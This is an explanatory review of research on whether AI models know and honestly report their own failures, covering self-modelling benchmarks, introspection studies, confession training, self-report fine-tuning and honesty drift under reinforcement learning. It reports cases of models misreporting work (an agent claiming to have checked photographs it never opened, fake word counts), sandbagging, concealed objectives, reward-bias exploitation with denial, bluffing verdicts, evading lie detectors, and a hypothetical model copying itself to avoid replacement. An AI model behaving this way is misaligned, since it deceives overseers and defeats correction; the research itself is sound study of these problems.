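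### An outdated picture of itself

Blandfort and Pawar suggest that models take their picture of themselves from training text about AI assistants. If so, that picture will mostly fit older systems, because the text was written before the model existed. Blandfort and Pawar add that nothing in training rewards a model for keeping track of its own habits.

Experiments from December 2026 fit this account. In *LLMs don't know who they are*, Variengien (2026) asked the latest Claude and OpenAI models which model they thought they were, without the hidden instructions that normally tell them in a chat product. The models identified their family, such as Claude or ChatGPT, but not their tier, such as Haiku or Opus, or their version.

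Variengien also asked models to estimate their own scores on Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. Recent models underestimated themselves. Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest public models, gave itself about the same score as Claude Haiku 5.5, a model in Anthropic's smallest tier.

The models then had free access to the web and to programming tools, which they could use to test their abilities, but they barely changed their estimates. They mainly looked for clues about which model they were rather than testing what they could do. Most of the changes came when a model found the date its training data ended and concluded that it must have been released later.

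Variengien describes the results as quick experiments. A model's inability to name itself matters little in practice because a chat product usually supplies the name. Its lack of information about its own abilities could matter more. If an agent's information about itself fits a model from two years ago, it may warn about weaknesses that developers have since fixed, and it has no basis for warning about new ones.

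Some models even get their own model family wrong. A survey of 190 models, *who do llms self identify as*, asked each model eight short questions, such as "Who are you?", five times each in eight languages. About 60% of the models gave a wrong name at least once in their 320 answers, but the median model did so in less than 1% of its answers. Across all models and languages, about 8% of answers gave a wrong name, with the fewest errors in English. Claude Opus 4.8 gave wrong names only in Chinese.

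Models also have trouble recognising their own writing. *Know Thyself?* (2025) asked ten models whether they or another model had written a text, and their accuracy was rarely above chance. They strongly tended to credit famous models, GPT and Claude, which again seems to reflect knowledge about AI in general rather than about themselves. Earlier researchers had reported above-chance recognition in some models, so the question remains open.

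Underestimation is surprising, since chatbots have usually been too confident. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, a 2026 conference paper, found that models overestimated their chances of completing tasks. Several frontier models became more overconfident as they worked through multi-step tasks, and reasoning models did no better than others. Larger and newer models were generally no better at telling which tasks they would fail, although Claude models did improve.

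The two findings can both be true, because a model may overestimate its chances on the job in front of it and still underestimate how it compares with other current models. For the museum, overestimating its chances on the job is the dangerous error. The overconfidence study found that models made roughly sensible decisions given their own estimates, but the estimates were too high. Some models lowered their estimates after seeing their own failures in the same session and made much better decisions as a result, while others learned nothing from their failures.

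### Will this change your answer?

It is hard for a model to predict how often it will fail across a whole class of situations, but it might do better with a narrower question about a single prompt. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, August 2026) presents a benchmark of such questions. The paper defines "self-modelling" as correctly answering questions about one's own behaviour, whatever the source of the knowledge, so the benchmark doesn't require privileged access.

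It has nine types of task. In four, the model predicts whether an edit to a prompt would change its answer, estimates how likely that is, picks which of three edits is most likely to change it, or writes an edit that would. In the other five, the model identifies the part of a prompt that most affects its output, predicts its full output, estimates its chance of answering correctly, recalls its confidence, or estimates how often its output would contain some feature. The researchers then run the model on the prompts and compare its behaviour with what it said.

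A high raw score can mean little here, as with the model that always reports success. Zeng and colleagues therefore calculate a skill score by subtracting the score of a simple rule, such as always predicting the most common outcome. The rule uses the model's overall pattern but ignores the individual question. A skill score of zero means the model did no better than the rule, and a negative score means it did worse.

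The 18 models on the leaderboard showed some skill but were far from perfect, and the strongest models overall were not always the best at this. Some smaller and mid-tier models beat several frontier ones at judging whether an edit would change the answer.

A model can fail to recognise a weakness even when researchers point to the exact words that trigger it. In one published failure, GPT-5.5 correctly answered a simple arithmetic problem with 623, but after researchers added a short misleading statement, it answered 622 in nine of ten attempts. When they asked whether the added statement would change its answer, it said no. Gemini 3.1 Pro made the same wrong prediction and gave the wrong number in every attempt.

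Claude Opus 4.7 made a different kind of error on a programming exercise. When researchers asked how likely it was to use at least one function from a list of standard built-ins, it said 92%, explaining that this was the usual way to write such a program. It did so in only one of five attempts. Five attempts are too few to estimate the true rate precisely, but if it were 92%, a result this low would occur in only about one of every 5,000 sets of five. Opus 4.7 had described what programmers commonly do. The agents that reported a "typical" proof review instead of the one they had performed made a similar mistake.

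Zeng and colleagues trained models in these skills by generating questions from about 100 datasets and rewarding correct predictions, then tested them on material they had held back. Training on a mixture of the tasks raised the overall skill of all three open models they tried (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B). Training on one type of question sometimes helped with others. A second method, training models to predict how longer conversations would turn out, improved the benchmark performance of Llama and GPT-OSS but made Qwen3-8B worse.

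Blandfort and Pawar had less success when they trained four models on records of the models' own behaviour. The models learned to predict what the records covered, but this did not transfer broadly to other evaluations. The training also changed the models' behaviour, so a model could end up accurately describing how it behaved before the training. For example, an agent might learn from its records that it skips a fifth of its checks, while the same training makes it skip a third.

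Zeng and colleagues largely avoided that problem by scoring each trained model against its own current behaviour. They also made relatively small changes to the models, and recalculating the correct answers during training made no significant difference. But most of their benchmark questions concern one prompt at a time, while Blandfort and Pawar asked for rates across many situations. A model may learn to answer questions about single prompts without getting better at estimating rates, which is usually necessary for identifying its weaknesses.

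### Privileged access

The strongest earlier claim that models have privileged access to themselves came from Binder and colleagues in 2024. They trained one model to predict its own behaviour and trained a second model on the first one's actual behaviour to make the same predictions. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports that models predicted themselves better than other models could. Binder and colleagues then changed a model's behaviour with further training, and it still predicted itself well. They concluded that the model had information about itself that was not in its training data.

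Zeng and colleagues ran a comparable test and did not consistently find the same advantage. They trained Llama and Qwen models to predict how likely an edit was to change an answer, then had each predict the other's behaviour as well as its own. The Qwen model predicted Llama's behaviour better than Llama did. Self-prediction did have an advantage when they paired Qwen3-8B with GPT-OSS-20B. General ability seems to have mattered at least as much as whether the model was predicting itself.

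This weakens the case for privileged access but doesn't disprove it. A strong outside model can make better predictions even if the weaker model has some privileged access to itself, just as an experienced doctor may predict the course of an illness better than the patient who feels the symptoms. To detect a small advantage from privileged access, researchers would need to compare the model with outside observers of equal ability.

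Blandfort and Pawar also object that the second model in Binder and colleagues' test may have done worse because it had too few examples to learn from, and not because the first model had privileged access to itself. They consider the measured behaviour of other models a harder comparison. But they also studied a different kind of prediction. They suggest the results might differ because a property of one answer is present in the computation that produces that answer, so training might connect a report to it. A model could then have privileged access to a property of a single answer but not to its own general tendencies.

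A correct self-report doesn't have to come from introspection either. Lindsey describes research suggesting that a model used one mechanism to decide whether it knew a person or thing and separate ones to retrieve facts about it. The first mechanism could let a model recognise a gap in its knowledge without inspecting the facts. This would be useful to the museum, but only for the kinds of gap the model had learned to detect.

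Experiments that inject concepts into models have not settled whether models can introspect. Shiller (2026), in *LLM Introspection*, repeated many of these experiments on a wide range of models in December and called the results "fairly messy". He found that other explanations could account for much of what had looked like introspection in openly available models. The most plausible candidates for real introspection are the leading companies' own models, which outsiders can't test this way.

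### Reporting a behaviour that training put there

Researchers can also train a new habit into a model and test whether it notices. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports that Betley and colleagues trained models on examples of a behaviour without describing it in words. One model trained on examples of insecure code could afterwards state that the code it wrote was insecure. General knowledge about AI assistants would not have given it that answer, so this is among the best evidence that a model can name its own weaknesses.

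A later paper, *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (Kutsyk and Zieliński, 2026), reports that this kind of self-report becomes much less reliable when a behaviour appears only under narrow conditions. Auditors most need to hear about those behaviours because ordinary tests are unlikely to trigger them.

Kutsyk and Zieliński tried to get models to reveal such behaviours. They used eight versions of the open model Qwen3-14B. Seven had an implanted behaviour, such as switching to French after a secret cue or giving false answers, and the eighth, a control, had none. For each version they trained an adapter, a small add-on to the model. The adapter kept the internal pattern associated with the new training active while the model answered general questions about itself, such as whether it responded unusually. Researchers also train models to admit hidden objectives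 directly, but Kutsyk and Zieliński assume that the auditor doesn't know what the behaviour is.

They compared it with an existing method that trains one adapter on a collection of models with known behaviours and then applies that adapter to new models.

| | Task-specific adapter | Existing general adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that produced at least one correct report | 66% | 39% |
| All answers that confidently named a wrong behaviour | 29% | 59% |

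The first row is a generous measure because the researchers asked the model each question five times and counted a success if any answer was right. A method with an independent 20% chance of being right on each answer would score 67%. An auditor who didn't already know which answer was right would have to test them all.

The general adapter was nearly perfect on some behaviours and useless on others. When it failed, nearly all its answers confidently described a behaviour the model did not have. The task-specific adapter gave some correct reports on every version, and more of its failures were harmless generalities about being an assistant. Human raters confirmed that it gave fewer reports of false behaviours, but they found a smaller improvement than the automated judge had.

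The adapter might have been summarising the model's training data instead of reporting what the model had learned. To check, the researchers trained adapters at five points during one model's training. The adapters gave a correct report on at most 8% of questions while the model had learned little or none of the hidden behaviour, and on more than half once the model performed it reliably. The training data were the same throughout, so the reports depended on what the model had learned. The researchers ran this check on only one behaviour.

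These results show that a model can contain evidence of an acquired weakness that it would not mention when asked, but they don't show that it could have reported the weakness unprompted. The researchers had to find the relevant internal pattern and train an add-on around it, which required the model's weights and training data. A developer could do this with its own model, but the museum could not with a commercial agent.

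### Saying and doing

Even a model's sincere answer about what it would do might not describe what an agent built on that model would do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, criticise the many safety tests that describe a situation to a model in a few sentences and ask how it would act.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young compare these tests with personality questionnaires. A psychologist can use a questionnaire to measure extraversion only if people who describe themselves as outgoing also behave that way. Similarly, the tests assume that a bare model's answers will match its actions once a developer connects it to tools and lets it work as an agent. They think few of the tests' designers have justified this assumption.

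They identify four differences between the two settings: what the model receives, what it can do, how it interacts with its surroundings, and how it processes information internally. In one of their examples, a model might copy itself to avoid being replaced. In a questionnaire, the model reads a plain statement of the threat and the opportunity, then answers yes or no. An agent in an office would find the news about its replacement among lunch plans, a fire safety policy and a cheerful email about an upgrade, and nobody would point out that it had a moral decision to make.

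The museum's agent was in a similar position. If someone had asked whether it would claim to have checked photographs it had never opened, it would surely have said no. But no one asked during the job, when it was dealing with a time-out message and a long transcript and had a summary to write.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young concede that their evidence is preliminary and that whether models' answers match their actions is still an open empirical question. Blandfort and Pawar's agent evaluations bear on this question because they compared models' predictions with what the models did as agents, and the predictions were poor. But those models often predicted their text-only behaviour badly too, so the difference between a model and an agent can't fully explain the poor predictions.

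### Security weaknesses

An attacker may persuade a model to produce harmful content, or hide instructions in a page that an agent reads. A model that could identify its own vulnerabilities to such attacks would help its developer fix them before anyone was harmed.

Miao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive and Explicit &lt;safe&gt;*, tested whether two open reasoning models could recognise a danger they had just missed. They showed each model requests that had already led it to produce harmful content, along with its earlier reasoning, and asked it to review the safety of both. The models identified the risk in 44.79% to 100% of these cases, depending on the model and the set of requests.

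The two ends of that range rest on very different amounts of evidence. The 100% comes from a single case, because Qwen3-8B had failed on only 0.5% of the 200 requests in that set. The 44.79%, which is both the worst result and the most heavily tested, comes from nearly 1,000 requests in the hardest set that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B had failed on. The model overlooked the danger again in more than half of them.

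The review included only requests that had already produced harm, so a model that called everything dangerous would have scored 100%. Later results make this less of a worry. Miao and colleagues trained the models to carry out a similar review before answering, and Qwen3-8B's rate of harmful answers on the hardest set fell from 42.8% to 23.2%. Its refusals of harmless requests also fell slightly, from 3.2% to 2%, so the trained model was evidently not treating every request as a threat.

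Reviewing one's reasoning can therefore prevent some failures at the last moment. This is a different skill from naming a weakness in advance, because the model already has the dangerous request in front of it and has been told to look for a safety problem. The researchers also didn't have a second model review the same reasoning, so the results can't show whether a model is especially good at recognising its own mistakes. Both models have about eight billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and are far smaller than today's leading systems.

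Self-reports might also help people who test a model's defences. In preliminary experiments, Zeng and colleagues found that a model's explanations of its behaviour could suggest useful ideas to try, though the benefit was small and depended on the setting. They recommend checking any such explanation against the model's behaviour, because an unreliable one can be worse than none if it takes up time an auditor would have used to find a real flaw. They also warn that an accurate explanation could help an attacker as much as an auditor, so there is reason to treat self-described weaknesses as sensitive.

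So if the museum's agent warns that hidden instructions on a web page could mislead it, the museum should take the warning seriously, since the problem affects agents in general. It should put much less trust in an agent's assurance that it would ignore such instructions. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrongly predicted that a misleading statement would not affect their arithmetic, which is a far simpler case.

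None of these studies asked a leading commercial model to list its own security weaknesses and then had independent testers look for them. Such a study would need the same controls as the tests of ordinary behaviour. Researchers would have to compare the model's list with one it wrote about AI agents in general and with one that another model wrote after reading the same documents, and count the weaknesses that the model named but did not have. Blandfort and Pawar's nine evaluations included misuse and lying under pressure but did not measure resistance to hidden instructions, and Zeng and colleagues' benchmark used short text tasks without tools or memory. It is therefore unknown whether a current agent can identify a security flaw of its own that its developer has not found.

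## Can training make models admit their failures?

The museum can't retrain its agent, but the agent's developer can, and could reward it for admitting failures as well as for good work. This is difficult because one score usually covers the whole answer. If the grader gives "all checked" a higher score than "1,400 photographs left unchecked", any reward for honesty has to be larger than that difference.

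### A separate report with its own score

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to avoid this conflict. The model first answers the user as usual, and the training system scores the answer for correctness, helpfulness, style, safety and other qualities. The developer then sends a message requesting a confession, which is a report on whether the answer followed the model's instructions. The model lists every instruction the answer should have met, including unstated ones, and explains whether the answer met each one. It also lists anything it was unsure about.

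A second model, the judge, scores the confession only for honesty, and that score never affects the score for the main answer. A model that cheated keeps any reward it got by cheating and gets more for admitting it. During such training, the museum's agent could falsely claim to have checked every photograph and still be rewarded for confessing that it had not.

The judge isn't told what really happened, so a model could try to fool it as well. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain why they expect honesty to earn more reward. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming problem and a 50% chance of tricking the program that grades it, so it does better by tricking the grader. When it has to confess, it could try to trick the judge too, again with a 50% chance of success. It could also admit the trick and point to the lines of code that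 fooled the grader, which are easy to find and verify. If the judge accepts such an admission more than half the time, honesty earns more reward on average.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to confess its failures, using relatively little computing power and data. It then tested the model on unfamiliar tasks designed to get it to cheat, scheme, break instructions or invent facts. One user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model didn't count reliably, but it wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence as though it had. In its confession, it said it had not kept to the word counts.

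Averaged across the tests, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of all its answers, good ones included, or 44 out of every 1,000. If it had failed in 500 of those 1,000 answers, it would have confessed to 91% of its failures, but if it had failed in only 100, it would have confessed to 56%.

False confessions were uncommon. Barak and colleagues found that when nothing had gone wrong, the model usually said so or didn't raise the subject, and training had little effect on this.

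According to OpenAI, nearly all the missed confessions came from confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model hadn't realised it had made a mistake. This limits the method's usefulness for factual errors, such as a wrong date that the museum's model gives on every attempt.

### Better confessions or more honest ones?

Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a somewhat improved version of the training. After training, a model that had misbehaved was more likely to say plainly that it had broken an instruction, where earlier it might only have said it was unsure.

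The exception was a test of sandbagging, which means doing badly on purpose. The model had read that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%. After training, its confessions on this test appeared to get worse. Most of the apparent misses were borderline cases in which the model admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say it had done so to avoid scoring above 50%.

It is unclear whether the improvement elsewhere came from greater honesty. GPT-5 Thinking already confessed fairly well without the training, and when OpenAI's researchers examined the failed confessions, they found no deliberate omissions either before or after training. The tests gave the model reasons to misbehave in its answers but no obvious reason to lie about it afterwards, so there may have been little dishonesty to remove. The training may instead have taught the model to check more instructions and describe its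 failures more exactly.

A museum would welcome more thorough confessions, but they don't show that the training would work on a model that was trying to hide something. To test that, researchers would need to apply the training to a model that already lies in its confessions and see whether it stops.

One of OpenAI's experiments comes closer. The company deliberately chose a judge that was bad at counting words to score both the answers and the confessions. The model learned to fool the judge by putting false word counts in its answers, like those in the letter. It could have fooled the same judge in its confessions, but those became more accurate during training, until the model admitted nearly every failure. The researchers knew the real word counts, so this result doesn't depend on the judge's scores.

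However, OpenAI did not run the same training without a reward for confessions, so the confessions might have improved anyway as the model became more familiar with its own trick.

A small independent reproduction with Qwen3-8B also produced more honest confessions about word counts. The confessions stayed honest when the prompt warned that the system would reject failed answers, but honest ones almost disappeared when the prompt ordered the model to claim full compliance regardless of the truth. In a separate test on models without confession training, most wrong confessions went away when the prompt made the model number every word before reporting. Those models had apparently reported without counting, rather than hiding their miscounts.

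### Learning to admit planted mistakes

Li, Phuong and Tan (2026), in *Spilling the Beans*, tested models that had something to hide. They used GPT-4.1 to write 385 school-level questions and turned each into two short conversations, one with a right answer and one with a wrong answer. In both, the user then asks whether the answer was true, and the model replies honestly. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on all 770 conversations, a method they call self-report fine-tuning, so it learned both to make the mistakes and to admit them.

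The test was very different from the training. The model had an ordinary job, such as tutoring a user or booking flights, and a secret objective, such as getting the user's email address or booking only with one expensive airline. It was instructed to keep the objective confidential. The researchers questioned the model after the job, which took 20 to 150 turns.

| | GPT-4.1 | After self-report fine-tuning |
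|---|---|---|
| Admitting a hidden objective when there was one (F1 score) | 0 | 0.98 |
| Details of the objective revealed | 0% | 28% to 100%, depending on the task |
| Following the developer's instructions when the user's conflicted with them | 72% | 61% |

The F1 score combines the share of hidden objectives the model admitted with the share of its admissions that were true, and a perfect score is 1. The trained model claimed a hidden objective in at most 1% of the runs without one. For the second row, the researchers divided each objective into three details and counted a detail only if it appeared in at least half of ten interrogations. They also inserted a false admission into the conversation to get the untrained model to make more admissions, but it still revealed nothing.

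These results are about disclosing hidden instructions rather than admitting failures. The objective was written in the model's context, so reporting it took no special self-knowledge. The model also reported what it had been told to do whether or not it had succeeded, and success rates ranged from 45% to 100%. The third row suggests another partial explanation, since a model that obeys its developer less will also be more likely to ignore an order to keep a secret. Li and colleagues doubt that this was the main cause but say future tests should rule it out.

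After the training, the model carried out its hidden objectives about as often as before, and it was no easier for a monitoring model to catch.

### Why the planted mistakes matter

A developer would prefer to teach a model to admit its failures honestly without also teaching it to give wrong answers. Li and colleagues tried this by showing a model wrong answers and training it only on the honest replies. The trained model revealed no details of its hidden objectives on any task.

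The likely reason is that GPT-4.1 already answered such questions honestly 99% of the time, so it had little to learn from the replies. Training it only to make the mistakes lowered that figure to 72%, compared with 50% for guessing. In the full method, training on the mistakes seems to make the model less truthful, and training on the admissions then corrects this. That correction is what carried over to the secret objectives.

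Developers may not be able to make a model honest by adding more examples of questions it already answers honestly. They may have to find situations in which it would otherwise lie. Wang and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2025 that training models to report their own lies raised their honesty from 27% to 52% on average across five quite different tests. In three of those tests, the models had previously learned to lie about particular facts, and the honesty training didn't cover those facts.

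In 2026, Chaurasia, Tan and Li looked for a safer version of self-report fine-tuning. They replaced its planted errors with mistakes GPT-4.1 made naturally and compared the two kinds of training.

| | Untrained GPT-4.1 | Trained on planted errors | Trained on its own errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers to questions GPT-4.1 normally gets right | 9% | 48% | 11% |
| Confessions to wrong answers minus confessions to right ones, under orders to conceal mistakes | about 5 points | 48 points | 5 points |
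| Admits that one of its own natural errors is wrong | not given | 27% | 47% |

Each row comes from a separate test. In the first, the model trained on planted errors got nearly half of the easy questions wrong, so nobody would want to release it. Training on natural mistakes avoided this damage but no longer helped much when the model was under pressure to conceal, or when researchers asked about hidden objectives. Chaurasia and colleagues call this a negative result. They couldn't explain it, and they tested only one model, mostly with a single training run for each version.

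The last row matters most for the museum. The version trained on planted errors was by far the best at revealing secrets. It rejected 89% of the wrong answers that it would never have given, but when it saw its own natural mistakes, it admitted only 27% of them. Getting a model to disclose a secret is therefore poor evidence that it will admit to getting a date wrong.

Using the trained model only as an auditor can keep the benefit without the damage. Li and colleagues had ordinary GPT-4.1 do the work, then questioned the trained version about the transcript. The trained version still did far better than the untrained model, though it revealed fewer details and was easier to mislead with an innocent cover story.

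### A part of the model that is only ever honest

Confession training also relies on the hope that a model won't carry the habits it learned for its main answers into its confession. Wang and colleagues tested this by reserving a marked block of the model's output for honest statements and never rewarding a lie there. They tried giving the block its own writing style and training the model to lie in its ordinary answers to the same questions. The model told the same lies inside the block as outside it, and none of this worked better than making the model more honest in general and then asking it to use the block.

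In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) had more success with a firmer separation between answering and reviewing. They trained an honest reviewer as an adapter that is off while the model answers and is then switched on to review the answer. The reviewer can't change how the model does its ordinary work, so a developer could make the reviewer as cautious as they liked.

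They tested it on a copy of Llama-3.3-70B that other researchers had trained to exploit a set of invented biases, such as a supposed preference for answers that mention a country's population, and to deny doing so. Half of the answers in the test showed such behaviour.

| Reviewer | Flagged answers that exploited a bias | Passed clean answers |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 0% | 100% |
| Ordinary Llama-3.3-70B | 46.1% | 98.3% |
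| The model with the honest reviewer switched on | 96.6% | 95.3% |

The ordinary Llama had never learned the invented biases, so it could detect only what looked odd from outside. The reviewer often named the particular bias, even though none of these biases appeared in its training examples. A version trained without any topics related to exploiting rewards did just as well. The reviewer must therefore have drawn on something the altered model had learned, which it could not have done if it had picked up only an honest tone.

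Dietz and colleagues trained each version once and reported the best result from two to four wordings of the request. Their comparison doesn't show that the separate reviewer was necessary, because the same examples might have made the ordinary assistant more candid. The reviewer was also exposing a habit that training had created, which is easier to plan for than an agent's misreading of a time-out.

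### Equal skill, unequal honesty

All these methods reward honest reports or provide examples of them. Much of the training that makes models good at mathematics and programming does neither, because it rewards only answers that pass an automated check for correctness.

Feng and colleagues studied what such training does to a model that already admits its failures. In their main task, the model must combine four numbers to reach a target. They first taught a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to report when it had failed, and then trained it with a reward for correct solutions only.

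Suppose a model fails a puzzle twice. The first time it admits that it didn't reach the target, and the second time it presents a wrong sum as correct. Both attempts score zero, so the reward doesn't favor the honest one. Training the model to solve more puzzles still changes how it writes, which can also change how it reports its failures.

The researchers ran this training 20 times, changing only the random choices. They then repeated the experiment with other models.

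| Model | Training runs | Puzzles solved | Failures admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 20 | 34% to 49% | 26% to 90% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 20 | 38% to 49% | 7% to 90% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, asked in the prompt to report failures | 8 | 30% to 62% | 6% to 63% |

For the first model, the share of failures it admitted varied 3.9 times as much from run to run as the share of puzzles it solved. A developer who looked only at puzzle scores could have unknowingly picked a model that admits a quarter of its failures over one that admits nine in ten.

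The training's effect on honesty varied from run to run. The model admitted 67.7% of its failures before training and an average of 62.8% afterward, but ten of the runs ended above the starting level and ten below, so a developer couldn't predict the result.

Very small changes were enough to produce these differences. In one experiment, the researchers kept every random choice the same and changed only how the computer divided up the calculations. The mathematics was identical, but the numbers were rounded slightly differently. Across six such arrangements, the share of failures admitted ranged from 19% to 85%. When the researchers repeated an arrangement, they got exactly the same model.

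They also saved a model halfway through training and resumed training from that point ten times, changing only the randomness in the model's later attempts. They ran eight such tests. In the one with the widest spread, the share of failures the model admitted at the end of training ranged from 11% to 88% across runs. The spread was usually much smaller, with a median standard deviation (how far runs typically fall from their average) of 10 percentage points. Even so, a model's honesty halfway through training could be a poor predictor of its honesty at the end.

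To find out whether admissions of failure were a special case, the researchers taught the model to say "Thanks for the question" without any rule for when to say it. After training, the phrase appeared in 0% to 90% of answers, depending on the run. They then made the phrase depend on a marker in the prompt, and in 19 of 20 runs the model followed that rule perfectly to the end. The instability therefore seems to affect whatever the training leaves unspecified, including minor habits such as thanking the user.

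The reward can also discourage admissions indirectly, because training makes everything in a failed attempt somewhat less likely, and admissions of failure appear only in failed attempts. In a pilot with three pairs of runs, shielding the admission from this penalty raised the disclosure rate by 19 points on average. But larger follow-ups didn't show that shielding made the runs more alike, so the penalty doesn't explain most of the variation between them.

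### Keeping the old habit

A developer could reward admissions directly, as OpenAI did. Feng and colleagues note that this works only while the model still makes some admissions to reward, and only for behaviour the developer has thought to score. They tried a more general remedy, penalising the model for departing from how it wrote before the training. They applied the penalty only to failed attempts in the correct format, so that the model could change freely where it succeeded.

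In the main experiment, the penalty cut the standard deviation of disclosure from 18.9 to 8.9 percentage points. It also slowed learning, which accounts for part of the effect. Compared with ordinary runs that had reached the same puzzle score, the reduction was smaller, from 13.9 points to 8.9. On a second task, finding the shortest path through a network, the penalty cut the standard deviation by about 70%, but the share of problems the model solved also fell by about 8 percentage points.

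This drawback may arise because the remedy constrains the failed reasoning that comes before any admission, and the model has to change that reasoning to solve more puzzles. Constraining it produced most of the benefit, while protecting only the last part of the answer, where an admission would appear, had no detectable effect.

The results were better with a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen. Across 19 pairs of runs, the spread fell from 28 points to 9, and the share of puzzles the model solved rose by 6.9 points. It stayed silent after 2% of its failures instead of 21%, and falsely claimed success after 14% instead of 27%. This is one model on one task, so it doesn't show that the remedy stops reducing the share of puzzles solved as models grow.

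The penalty preserves a model's initial tendency to admit failure or not. It left the smallest Qwen model's average admission rate about the same, so a model that rarely admitted failure at the start would probably still have rarely admitted it after training.

It is unclear how far the instability extends. Puzzle scores also varied widely for the largest model, which had 32 billion parameters. Smaller experiments with models from the Gemma and Phi families didn't show the same large spread. Nobody has published results from training a leading commercial model 20 times, which would be extremely expensive. Feng and colleagues therefore recommend measuring each model's honesty instead of assuming that a training recipe will reproduce it.

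### The price of an honest answer

Some rewards favour false reports. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) studied a model that judges whether programs are correct. To give the verdict "buggy", it must supply an input on which the program fails, and a checker can confirm the failure. No test can fully confirm "correct", so they reward that verdict without checking it.

Suppose the program does contain a bug. A model that says "correct" is always rewarded, while a model that says "buggy" is rewarded only if its example works. Before training, one of the code models gave a working example 73.5% of the time. If both verdicts have the same reward, that model gets more reward on average by falsely saying "correct". Saying "buggy" gets more on average only if the reward for a working example is more than about 1.36 times as large (1 ÷ 0.735).

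This calculation predicted the outcomes well. In experiments with several small models, no run ended in habitual bluffing when the reward for an honest verdict was above the break-even value. Most runs below that value did. A few runs just below it recovered because the model got better at finding working examples before it stopped trying to find them.

Setting the reward for honesty far higher was also a mistake. When the reward for the honest verdict was three times the break-even level, the two code models called about half of the *correct* programs buggy. A developer who rewards confessions too generously, without a good way to check them, might end up with an agent that reports failures in work it has done properly.

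The same reasoning applies to "I don't know", which a grader can also reward without checking. If a model answers 70% of problems correctly and earns one point for each, rewarding "I don't know" with more than about 0.7 points should teach it to give up on problems it could have solved.

Bottman and Oblomkov also found that some models encoded information that their answers left out. On one of their logic tasks, a probe fitted before the training could still read the right verdict from a model's internal activity after the model had learned to bluff.

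### Has the model learned to be honest or to sound honest?

A judge can reward only what it can detect, so a model trained to confess might learn to write convincing confessions rather than accurate ones. If people relied on those confessions, they would be worse than none. There are some signs of this problem. OpenAI's researchers noticed that their judge tended to give longer confessions higher scores, and on some tests the trained model confessed slightly more often when it had done nothing wrong.

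However, a model that had learned only the style of a confession would get the details wrong, and in several of these experiments the models got them right. OpenAI's model admitted failures that the researchers could confirm by counting words. Its confessions also improved when scored by a different judge, which looked for one specific kind of misbehaviour in each test. Li and colleagues' model revealed the contents of its secret instructions and almost never claimed to have secrets when it had none.

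These experiments mostly involved failures that were easy to describe and verify. The argument that honesty earns more reward is weaker when a failure is subtle. Suppose the judge has a 1% chance of noticing tampering that the model doesn't mention, and a 5% chance of misunderstanding an honest explanation and marking it as wrong. The model then earns more reward by confessing to a few trivial faults and leaving out the tampering. OpenAI's researchers are trying to change these probabilities by giving the judge more computing time than the model and by penalising omissions heavily, but they haven't shown that this will work for failures the judge can't understand.

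*Avoiding AI Deception* (2025) reports that training against a lie detector can make a model either more honest or better at evading the detector. Deception fell when the detector caught a large share of lies and the training kept the model close to its starting point. Training methods that don't depend on the model's own latest answers also helped. Catching a large share of lies is hard outside the laboratory. In tests Anthropic published in August 2026, detectors trained to spot lies barely outperformed a model simply asked to look for them when both faced unfamiliar kinds of lie.

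To study whether training removes dishonesty, researchers usually have to make a model dishonest first. *Did you lie?* found that many models trained to lie don't verifiably believe the opposite of what they say, so earlier successes and failures at detecting their lies are hard to interpret. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) add that such models may not resemble ones that became dishonest through ordinary training. They propose testing honesty methods on models that developers have trained to censor certain subjects.

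The evidence supports using confessions to find failures that a model can recognise and a judge can check. The museum's unopened photographs are a good example, because the instruction to check them was explicit and the transcript shows which ones the agent opened. It would be harder for the agent to leave the photographs out of a confession than out of its summary, because a confession has to cover the instructions one by one. But Barak and colleagues warn that a model may answer every question honestly and still not mention a problem that nobody thought to ask about. If the agent had also shrunk every image to save space, a confession based on the museum's instructions might not mention it.

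## How do vulnerability reports written by AI compare with those written by people?

Most of the evidence on AI-written vulnerability reports concerns flaws that models find in other people's software. Finding those flaws requires no self-knowledge, so this evidence can't show whether a model would describe its own weaknesses as accurately as a human tester would.

But a model's vulnerability report is partly a self-report, because calling a flaw "confirmed" is a claim about the model's own checking as well as about the software. Maintainers and security firms have checked thousands of the models' findings.

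### What a report should contain

Suppose a model examines the image library behind the museum's website and concludes that a damaged photograph could crash it. Its report should list the affected versions, the conditions needed to exploit the flaw, and the steps to reproduce the crash. It should also explain what harm the flaw could cause, rate its severity and, if possible, propose a fix.

Much of the public evidence on the quality of vulnerability reports comes from Daniel Stenberg, the founder and a lead developer of curl, free software for transferring data over the internet. It has perhaps thirty billion installations in phones, cars and other devices. In his guide *Do excellent vulnerability reports* (2026), Stenberg asks reporters to write a short opening paragraph themselves, because someone who can't explain a problem in a few sentences hasn't understood it. He also wants a reproducer,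 a script or small program that triggers the flaw, because otherwise the maintainers have to write one. He rarely cares whether a person or an AI found the flaw, as long as it is real.

### curl's record

curl began paying rewards for real vulnerabilities in April 2019 through HackerOne, a platform that handles such reports. The programme brought in 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and cost more than $100,000, according to Stenberg's *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026). Before 2025 the confirmed rate, the share of reports that turned out to describe a real vulnerability, was above 15%. From 2025 it was below 5%, so the maintainers had to read more than twenty reports, on average, to find one real vulnerability.

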